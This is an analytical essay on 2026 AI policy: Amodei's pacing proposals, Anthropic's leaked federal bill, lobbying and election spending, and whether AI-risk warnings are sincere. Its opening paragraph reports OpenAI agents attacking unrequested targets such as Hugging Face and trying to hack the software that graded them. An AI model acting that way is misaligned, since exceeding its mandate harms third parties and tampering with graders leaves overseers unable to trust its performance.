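
On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the software that graded their performance. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

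His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

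Within hours, Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, presented these endorsements alongside the response of President Trump, who called the idea a "sick conspiracy" two days later. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, wrote that the call was gaining support among the largest companies.

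For once the leading developers had backed a restriction, and critics of regulatory capture had reason to be suspicious, because the second step would let competitors agree to hold back their products. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A month earlier he had told Gavin Baker that controlling the pace of the best models would hurt the frontier companies' business. Both statements can be true, since companies that slow down together may keep their rank even if they all earn less. But a company that could count on keeping its rank would give up much less than one that slowed down alone.

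The first step is different because outsiders who work inside a company and report its incidents would inconvenience that company without burdening its rivals. Altman matched the commitment on the same day, though it required little of him until evaluators arrived. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators.

### What the draft bill contained

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it the same day. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a statement in which a spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June and called them "sensible policies we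 believe Congress should act on".

Much of the draft was familiar. Frontier developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. The arguments were about the procedure for stopping a dangerous model, which would have worked like this:

1. A developer hires an independent evaluator. The evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and certifies its own competence, because the draft contained no licensing requirement and no standards for evaluators. The developer may pay the bill as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
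2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a listed kind must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
3. Commerce petitions the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and makes its own detailed case that the model is dangerous. It can't simply rely on the evaluator's report.
4. A judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and has to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.

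The judge could suspend a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal department, agency or officer could order a suspension.

The federal law would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The overridden laws would include SB 53 and RAISE, and presumably a law like the Massachusetts proposal.

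### Why safety advocates objected

The critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounted that the two representatives introduced the bill on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after releasing a longer discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act would also preempt some state laws, but it set standards for evaluators.

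Hashim (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the bill required a judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on the market. Calvin also thought the bill would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than under existing law, since it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

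Hashim's own strongest objection was that every improvement to the draft's rules would need another act of Congress, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and the states would have lost their power to fill the gap. Amodei had opened his June essay by complaining that Congress is too slow for AI.

Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, because it had good provisions on companies' security and addressed automated AI research and models that escape containment.

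The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown, but they might not have met the thresholds in his company's own bill. The swarm did minimal damage, and Amodei feared what a more capable one might do in 6 to 12 months. A judge who had to find an *imminent* risk of more than $1 billion in damage would probably have refused to suspend the model responsible.

### Anthropic's reply

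Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted his reply at length. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like in law, partly because ideas such as pacing were so new.

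He conceded most on preemption. He said the wording was "not precise enough". The company would clarify, he said, that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. But he added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't limit regulation somewhere. The history of the FRONTIER Act supports him. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before persuading Trahan.

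He defended the court procedure more firmly, arguing that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse and that courts already act quickly in emergencies over workplace safety and chemicals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that the workplace comparison supports the other side. Under that law, the labour secretary can get a temporary order without notifying the company first. He thought AI needed a similar rule that let the government take a model down at once and argue about it in court afterwards.

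Cimino said the thresholds came straight from California law. The numbers did, but California's SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for and report on, while the draft would have used them to limit when the government could intervene. A high threshold in a disclosure law means that companies report on fewer dangers, but in a law for blocking models it can leave a dangerous one in use. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

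Later that month, Amodei wrote a long reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the draft better. But he listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year, including its work on SB 53, where he said it had wanted a stronger text than the one California passed. He also mentioned its strict filters on biological questions and the delayed release of Mythos.

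The company gave another account in December. On the 7th, Amodei said he had never read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said some congressional offices had asked for language, and the team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document with preemption language that was too broad. He added that the company's position on regulation had not changed.

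This is in tension with the first statement, in which a spokesperson told Politico that Congress should act on these policies. Amodei quite possibly had not read the text. But somebody at Anthropic approved it for circulation, somebody else defended it to the press, and legislators would reasonably have taken it as the company's view.

### Was Anthropic afraid of the government?

Hashim and Mowshowitz each offered another explanation for the draft. Hashim called it the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic worried less about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone than about whether it might enforce them against Anthropic.

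Anthropic had grounds for this fear after the summer of 2026. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that when the government restricted foreign users' access to two of Anthropic's models, the company withdrew them from all users to avoid the risk of breaking the rules. Officials had decided on the restriction in a series of hurried phone calls. A company with that experience might sensibly want one agency, one court and a written standard.

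The explanation accounts well for the ban on suspensions by any other federal officer and for the judge's independence from Commerce. It can also explain the absence of federal standards for evaluators, because a hostile administration could write standards that only Anthropic would fail. It doesn't explain why the draft would have restrained state courts and legislatures, which had done nothing similar to Anthropic.

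Cimino wrote in his reply that the new power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, officials could have repeated what they did in the summer, and the draft would not have prevented what the company supposedly feared. Perhaps the drafters meant to prevent it and Cimino softened the text afterwards, or perhaps the bar on other agencies was narrower than it looked.

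### What the episode supports

A leaked draft should help distinguish the two kinds of capture. If a company were seeking entry-barrier capture, its private text should be tougher on rivals than its public proposal, for instance by requiring expensive accredited tests or placing a special burden on open-weight models. Anthropic's draft did the opposite. Its self-certified evaluators would compete on price, which would make testing cheap for a challenger, and its high bar for suspending a model would protect every developer. Some social media users still suspected that the company's strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors, but the leaked provisions offer little support for that suspicion and also weaken David Sacks's charge against the company.

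The draft fits corrosive capture better, because it asked in private for less than Anthropic had asked for in public. The differences from the June essay are large, and Amodei's next essay, published on 30 November, moved away from the draft again:

| | June essay and statements | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies that certify themselves | Testing and auditing, plus evaluators working inside the company |
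| Power to stop or slow development | Government may block unacceptable risks, with safeguards against abuse | Only a judge, for an imminent risk above the thresholds | Speed limits on self-improvement and a controlled pace at the frontier |
| State laws | Stay unless Congress passes a rigorous law | Several kinds give way | Stay in most areas, with federal law as a floor |

Compromise explains some of the October column. Republicans usually wanted preemption in exchange for their votes, and the FRONTIER Act included it too. But the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties and still set standards for evaluators, so Anthropic didn't need to drop such standards to win support. A company that opens a negotiation by asking for less than an already proposed bill would require usually wants less.

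The drafting may also have been careless, which is in effect what Amodei's December account says. But careless drafting should produce some mistakes that hurt developers as well as some that help them, and nearly all the provisions that critics attacked made it harder to act against a developer. Lawyers used to protecting a company could easily write such a text without anyone having planned to weaken the law. The good provisions on security and automated research are also evidence against a simple plan to weaken it.

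The draft is probably a sincere request for federal rules, written by people who were protecting their employer from the government and also protected it from the proposed rules. This partly supports the charge of corrosive capture, but only as an attempt. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because no law changed. The draft is weaker evidence about other companies, whose private texts have mostly not leaked. OpenAI's public framework, for example, might look better or worse beside its confidential drafts.

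Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own AI safety bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to an earlier Punchbowl story relayed by Newsquawk (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported in September that, according to Semafor's sources, this bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Anthropic's motive is unclear from the Punchbowl report, because a company could obstruct such a bill for being too strong or too weak. Some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell, for example, were resisting it because they wanted a larger role for the government.

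### Requests in early December 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements for a federal law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, to prevent complete recursive self-improvement, and would control the pace of progress at the frontier. The essay differed from the October draft on preemption, saying that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also wrote that a company that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

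These requests go well beyond what Anthropic asked for in 2025. A speed limit would restrict the company's own research at a time when AI was doing much of it. But Amodei wrote the essay six weeks after a public embarrassment, when asking for more was the obvious way to win back his critics. The essay is therefore weaker evidence of what the company wants than a text it never expected to be published.

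Amodei still rejected a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but argued that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. A week later, Amodei said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined.

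OpenAI's June framework was still its most detailed request. It would copy existing state laws and then preempt the states, which left OpenAI and Anthropic further apart on state law than they had been in October. Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor any rival to it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million in February to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Amodei said he would lobby in person over the coming months, in the states as well as in Washington.

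## Money, personal stakes and the order of events

American law requires companies to report what they spend on federal lobbying, so the totals are public. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of a Washington watchdog, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives separate figures for four companies in the first half of the year.

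| Company | Federal lobbying | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | about $7.5 million | July to September |
| Meta | $5.9 million | July to September |
| Google | about $6.5 million | January to June |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | January to June |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | January to June |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | January to June |

These totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled, but some of the money may have gone to fighting its blacklisting by the Pentagon. Most of the lobbying money probably goes toward opposing regulation, given how often Google and Meta have opposed bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated this when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the first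 half of the year and by June was asking Congress for compulsory testing.

### The 2026 midterms

The companies and their leaders spent far more on elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

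| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light regulation and one national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic, through a linked nonprofit |
| Largest contest | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |

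Anthropic's role is hard to determine. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, counted two gifts of $20 million to Public First Action, which his New York Post article calls a super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes a gift of millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First and says Anthropic prohibited spending the money on elections. Such a restriction is weaker than it seems, because a group with $20 million for its other work can save the rest of its donations for campaigns.

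Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. He finished second, and Leading the Future may have contributed to his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them.

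Public First made Bores its biggest investment, which is some evidence that its donors weren't trying to burden start-ups or simply follow Anthropic's preferences on legislation. Bores's RAISE Act exempted small companies, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had complained that an early version was too broad.

After the primaries both networks became cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, by Sledge's count. The largest such sum, $4.8 million, came from an arm of Leading the Future and a committee that promotes data centres, and backed Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest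 general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Public First had losses too, including in Florida, where it spent about $857,000 on a Republican who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed with about $260,000.

Win rates are a poor guide to whether this election spending worked. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the writer Molly White (2026) reported that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine defeats for the two industries together in the first twelve competitive races to be called. Much of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, and Republicans did badly in many places where AI was not an issue, so these results cannot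 show how many votes AI spending won or lost.

The money could also be effective without winning any seats if candidates kept quiet about AI for fear of having it spent against them. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, said this fear was why he began donating to candidates who take AI risks seriously (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. That month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

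Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and their leading figures to political committees and groups that hide their donors, and treats it as a single industry effort to buy policy. The total is useful, but combining contributions from OpenAI's president and Anthropic conceals that they funded opposite policies. The more persuasive part of the argument is that the industry's spending can drown out everyone else even when its members fund opposing sides.

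### Philanthropy and the policy fellows

Money also reaches the people who advise officials. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, called this "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* describes it as the main financial backer of AI safety groups and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks AI catastrophe among the most important problems.

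Under the programme, Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trained people with technical expertise and then helped them find placements of one or two years. Critics feared that the fellows would draw officials' attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased software. They also pointed to the funder's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who once led the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later went to work there.

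Horizon says government lacks people who understand new technology. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes its purpose as building a pipeline of technically skilled public servants, and says most fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. "Covertly" also seems too strong, since Open Philanthropy had published the names of the first 15 fellows in its own earlier programme, some of whom worked on biosecurity. Scientific societies have paid for congressional fellows since the 1970s. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donors to support Horizon's programme, reports that every fellow who finished it stayed in policy or public service. Donors will see this as success, and critics as influence that continues after the grant ends.

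The charge is weak as an accusation of profit-seeking. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, and strict tests for frontier models would burden Anthropic too. Some campaigners for a pause make the opposite complaint, that these funders avoid public campaigns against AI development to keep their influence inside the companies.

The charge is much stronger as a claim about influence. A congressional office with no AI specialist will rely heavily on one it gets for free, and a single foundation was paying for many of these specialists. Kevin Wei and his colleagues called this agenda-setting when companies did it, and the term should apply here too. Investors' allies who take government jobs deserve the same scrutiny. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both White House advisers on AI, came from venture capital, and Krishnan had been a partner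 at Andreessen Horowitz.

### Why funding can follow conviction

People who receive money from a funder worried about AI are usually worried themselves. The funder may have chosen people who already shared its worry, though critics often infer that the money produced it. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers fear an AI catastrophe, and that a foundation gives grants to 15 of them and to 5 of the others. Then 75% of the funded researchers are worried, compared with about 6% of the unfunded ones, even though the grants changed no one's mind.

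The grants would still change the debate, because the 15 worried researchers could write reports and meet officials full time while many of the other 80 were busy with other work. An official might then overestimate how common the worry is among researchers. The same thing happens when Leading the Future pays for advertisements supporting candidates who already favored light regulation.

Comparing what people said before and after the money arrived could help separate the two explanations. Nobody has done this systematically for AI policy, but the public record allows a rough comparison for some of the best-known speakers.

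### Which came first, the fear or the stake?

A financial interest can't have caused a belief that someone held before acquiring the interest.

| Speaker | Early warning | Position at the time | Later stake in an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1951 lecture: machines would probably take control at some stage | University of Manchester | None |
| Norbert Wiener | 1960 article: a machine may pursue a purpose its makers did not really want | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | None |
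| I. J. Good | 1965 article: machines could design ever better machines, and people would need to keep them docile | Oxford and a state computing laboratory | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2008 chapter: advanced AI could destroy humanity unless its designers got its goals right | A nonprofit he co-founded | None known |
| Sam Altman | February 2015 blog post on superhuman machine intelligence | President of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups | Co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 |
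| Dario Amodei | June 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning | Google | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |

Turing, Wiener and Good wrote about losing control of machines when they had nothing to sell, so AI companies did not invent that fear. A company could still use it for its own benefit. Good is also hard to cite in support of restrictions, because he opened his article by saying that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

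Yudkowsky helped found his institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, and only later decided that such AI would be dangerous by default, a conclusion that undermined his own project. His salary now depends on donors who share his worry, so Andreessen's remark about people paid to be doomers applies to him. But he reached this view when very few people would fund it.

Altman is the hardest case. In his February post, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he was writing to Elon Musk about starting an AI laboratory, in emails that came out when Musk sued OpenAI. He may already have had the idea when he wrote the post. In a follow-up post in March, he asked for government regulation and wrote that ideally "regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". A critic could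 reasonably read that as a call for a barrier to entry. But OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and for years Altman said he held no shares in it.

Dario Amodei and five colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The paper discussed problems such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Amodei was clearly thinking about safety before he had a company to protect. But the paper deliberately avoided extreme scenarios, so it is not evidence that he already expected the dangers he describes in 2026.

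Altman and Amodei both argued that, since somebody will build powerful AI, careful people should be among the first to do so. This turns a fear of AI into a reason to start an AI company. The argument may be correct, but its conclusion is very convenient, and the dates do not rule out that someone whose fear was entirely sincere reached it through self-interest.

The order of events does not show whether Andreessen's stake in technology shaped his views on AI. He co-founded the browser company Netscape in 1994 and his investment firm in 2009, before he published almost anything about AI, but he may have gone into technology because he already believed in it. Narayanan and Kapoor's motives are easier to judge because they came to see AI as a normal technology while they were academics, without an AI company to protect.

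### Warnings that cost something

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI let him keep them after the agreements became public, but his motives are better judged by what he expected when he refused. He later founded the AI Futures Project, where his worries about AI are a professional asset, but probably not enough of one to have justified risking the shares.

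Others gave up less by leaving their companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, but he was 75 and could have retired anyway. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to products. His criticism may be right, but he went from one well-paid job to another, joining Anthropic within two weeks.

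Jacob Coxon's case lies between these. He resigned specifically to raise the alarm, according to Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026), but it is unclear how much money he gave up. Employees who leave a start-up normally keep the shares they have earned and lose the rest, which can be worth a lot when the company is moving towards a stock-market listing, as Anthropic was.

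Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that, unlike after earlier resignations, important staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the departing researcher's view. They kept their jobs, so they gave up less than he did. Staying also makes them easier to accuse of hypocrisy, and a few may have found that unpleasant enough to count as a sacrifice.

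Some employees have acted against their employer's interests, or at least its leaders' politics, without leaving. Curi identified Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, as one of the donors to the safety side. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped to fund the other side. He then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, in part because of a revolt inside the company. Researchers with shares in OpenAI would presumably lose money if strict rules slowed the company down.

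Sincere people can be wrong, and people have taken personal risks for incompatible beliefs. Timnit Gebru lost her post at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing, but Kokotajlo thinks extinction is a serious possibility. A listener can't tell which of them to believe just from the risks they took.

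### An investor against his own company's policy

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, owns part of Anthropic through his investments. At a conference in September 2026 he said that "what OpenAI and Anthropic are pushing right now is very dangerous" and warned of an oligopoly controlling policy alongside the government. He was thinking partly of people close to the two companies who fund outside groups campaigning for stricter rules. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that he also said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic.

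If the rules would create an oligopoly, Anthropic's shareholders should profit from them, so Lonsdale, as a shareholder, was arguing against his own financial interest. That makes his criticism more credible than the same criticism from a competitor. But his firm, 8VC, also invests in many other technology companies, which might gain more from light regulation than his Anthropic shares would lose. Without knowing the size of each holding, an outsider can't tell whether he would gain or lose overall from the rules.

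Even if he was speaking entirely against his interests, that would be evidence that he was sincere, not that Anthropic was insincere. He accepted that safety "is a real thing" and objected to who would control the rules. Amodei could be honest about the danger and still propose something that leaves too much power with a few companies.

### Do warnings follow product launches?

If warnings are a form of advertising, companies should give more of them when they have something to sell. An early case, OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2, looks suspicious. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but held back the full version because it feared misuse. The announcement drew a lot of publicity. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time but needed capital, and about a month later it created a profit-making arm to attract investors. It released the full model in November, having seen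 no strong evidence of misuse.

A warning that coincides with a model release is weaker evidence of motive now that companies release models so often. Suppose a company makes ten notable releases a year, at least 15 days apart, and a critic counts any warning within a week of one as suspicious. Each release then makes 15 days suspicious, for a total of 150 days, or 41% of the year. Out of ten warnings on random dates, about four would coincide with a release. Eight or more would do so only about 1.5% of the time, so a pattern that strong would need an explanation.

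If warnings clustered around launches, advertising would be only one possible explanation. People learn what a model can do when its developer tests it, usually just before release. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish risk summaries with each new frontier model, so honest and cynical companies alike will issue warnings on launch day. Warnings between launches are better evidence against the marketing explanation than warnings at launches are for it.

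In September 2026 several warnings came close together. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Coxon resigned days after OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, said AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. Amodei called for a slowdown later that week. A shared reaction to alarming events, such as the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, could explain much of the timing, and so could imitation once the first warnings had attracted attention. Altman's warning is awkward for him because he has accused Anthropic of using fear to sell its own model.

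The warnings were bad publicity among voters and politicians. Curi reported that viral talk of catastrophe had made it harder for candidates to accept AI companies' money. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public dislike of data centres and of systems that their makers say will "maybe kill us all". Investors may have reacted differently. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion by late September, but their revenue was growing so fast that it is hard to know whether the warnings raised their valuations.

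The content of a warning may be better evidence of motive than its date. Advertisers want a product to seem powerful, and failures that make it seem stupid are of little use to them. In December 2016 Clark and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, published the experiment with the boat that drove in circles. This could have helped OpenAI recruit researchers who cared about safety, but it would have been an odd way to sell AI.

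## The censorship explanation: laws, investigations and court rulings

People who make the censorship charge are accusing others of wanting power over speech, and no public register tracks that in the way lobbying reports track money. Their argument usually runs as follows:

1. Officials pressed social media companies to remove lawful posts.
2. AI models will have more influence over speech than those companies did. A platform can delete a post that somebody has written, but a model can decline to write it or leave out an awkward fact, and the user may never notice.
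3. Safety rules give officials a hold over the few companies that build the best models.
4. Officials and campaigners want the rules because they intend to use that hold to control what models say.

Only the last step attributes a motive. Someone could accept the other three, and oppose AI regulation as a danger to free speech, without thinking that anyone had planned it.

### Pressure on social media companies

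Lawyers call informal government pressure on private companies to suppress speech "jawboning". The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) describes a months-long campaign in which White House officials pressed Facebook, Google and Amazon over books, videos and posts. The committee's Republican majority says Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in response by the end of 2021.

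Mark Zuckerberg partly confirmed this in a letter to the committee in August 2024. He wrote that senior officials had pressed Facebook for months to remove some content about COVID-19, including jokes. He said the pressure was wrong, but that the decisions had been the company's own. The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible action to protect public health and that companies should make independent choices. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed a case about this pressure, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the restrictions on their posts. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

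So the first step of the argument is largely true, but Democrats were not the only ones who asked platforms to remove posts. At a later House Judiciary Committee hearing, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat, submitted news articles reporting that Twitter had kept a database of Republican removal requests and that the first Trump administration had asked Facebook to take down posts about toppling statues. If both parties make such requests in office, the requests are poor evidence that one camp has a special plan for AI.

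A Senate Commerce Committee document extends the censorship argument from social media to AI. It accuses CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that Congress created with bipartisan support, of turning to censorship. It claims that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" now have their eyes on AI, and asks members of Congress to remember CISA before they create an AI agency. That is a reasonable warning about how agencies change. But it implies that the legislators who founded CISA did not intend censorship, and the same could be true of people who want an AI agency.

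### Andreessen's meetings with Biden officials

Marc Andreessen's account of meetings with officials in the spring of 2024 is the best-known evidence that the government planned to control AI. He and his partner Ben Horowitz described the meetings that July. According to Fortune (2024), they had told officials that regulating the technology itself, rather than its uses, might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. By their account, which they called "verbatim", the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that this research had vanished, and that the government could do the same again.

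Andreessen later told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials planned to have a few large companies under complete government control and had told him there was no point in founding new ones. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* reports that this led him to endorse Donald Trump.

The firm did meet senior officials. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the firm's list, which included the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the commerce secretary. But the published accounts don't attribute the remark about physics to any of them, and nobody has released notes or a recording. Sam Altman disputed the story, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. He had a reason to dispute it, because the story made OpenAI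 look like the beneficiary of a cartel.

The administration's published policy was much milder than the plan Andreessen describes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and share the results of safety tests, but didn't require a licence. In July 2024, a few months after the meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, which is hard to reconcile with a decision to reserve AI for a few big companies. Officials may have said more in private than they published. If the remark about physics was reported accurately, the speaker was describing what the government can do, and Andreessen could easily have taken it as a threat.

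Even if the account is entirely accurate, it is mainly about who may build AI and has little about what AI may output, so it supports the capture explanation more directly than the censorship one. The link to censorship is an inference, based on the idea that a government would find it easier to pressure three companies than three hundred. The meetings can't have caused Andreessen's opposition to regulation, since he had already warned of a "thought police" for AI in June 2023.

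David Sacks revived Andreessen's account on 1 March 2026, two days after the government moved to blacklist Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a project of a conservative media group, reports that he endorsed it and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. Such job moves are a fair reason to ask about influence, but a job taken in 2025 is very weak evidence of what was said at a meeting in 2024.

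Techdirt in turn argues that Andreessen and Horowitz wanted access and power all along. Its evidence includes Horowitz's complaints that he could not get a meeting with President Biden and that the head of the securities regulator had ignored at least six requests. But it is normal for investors to want meetings, and someone who resents being ignored can still report a conversation accurately.

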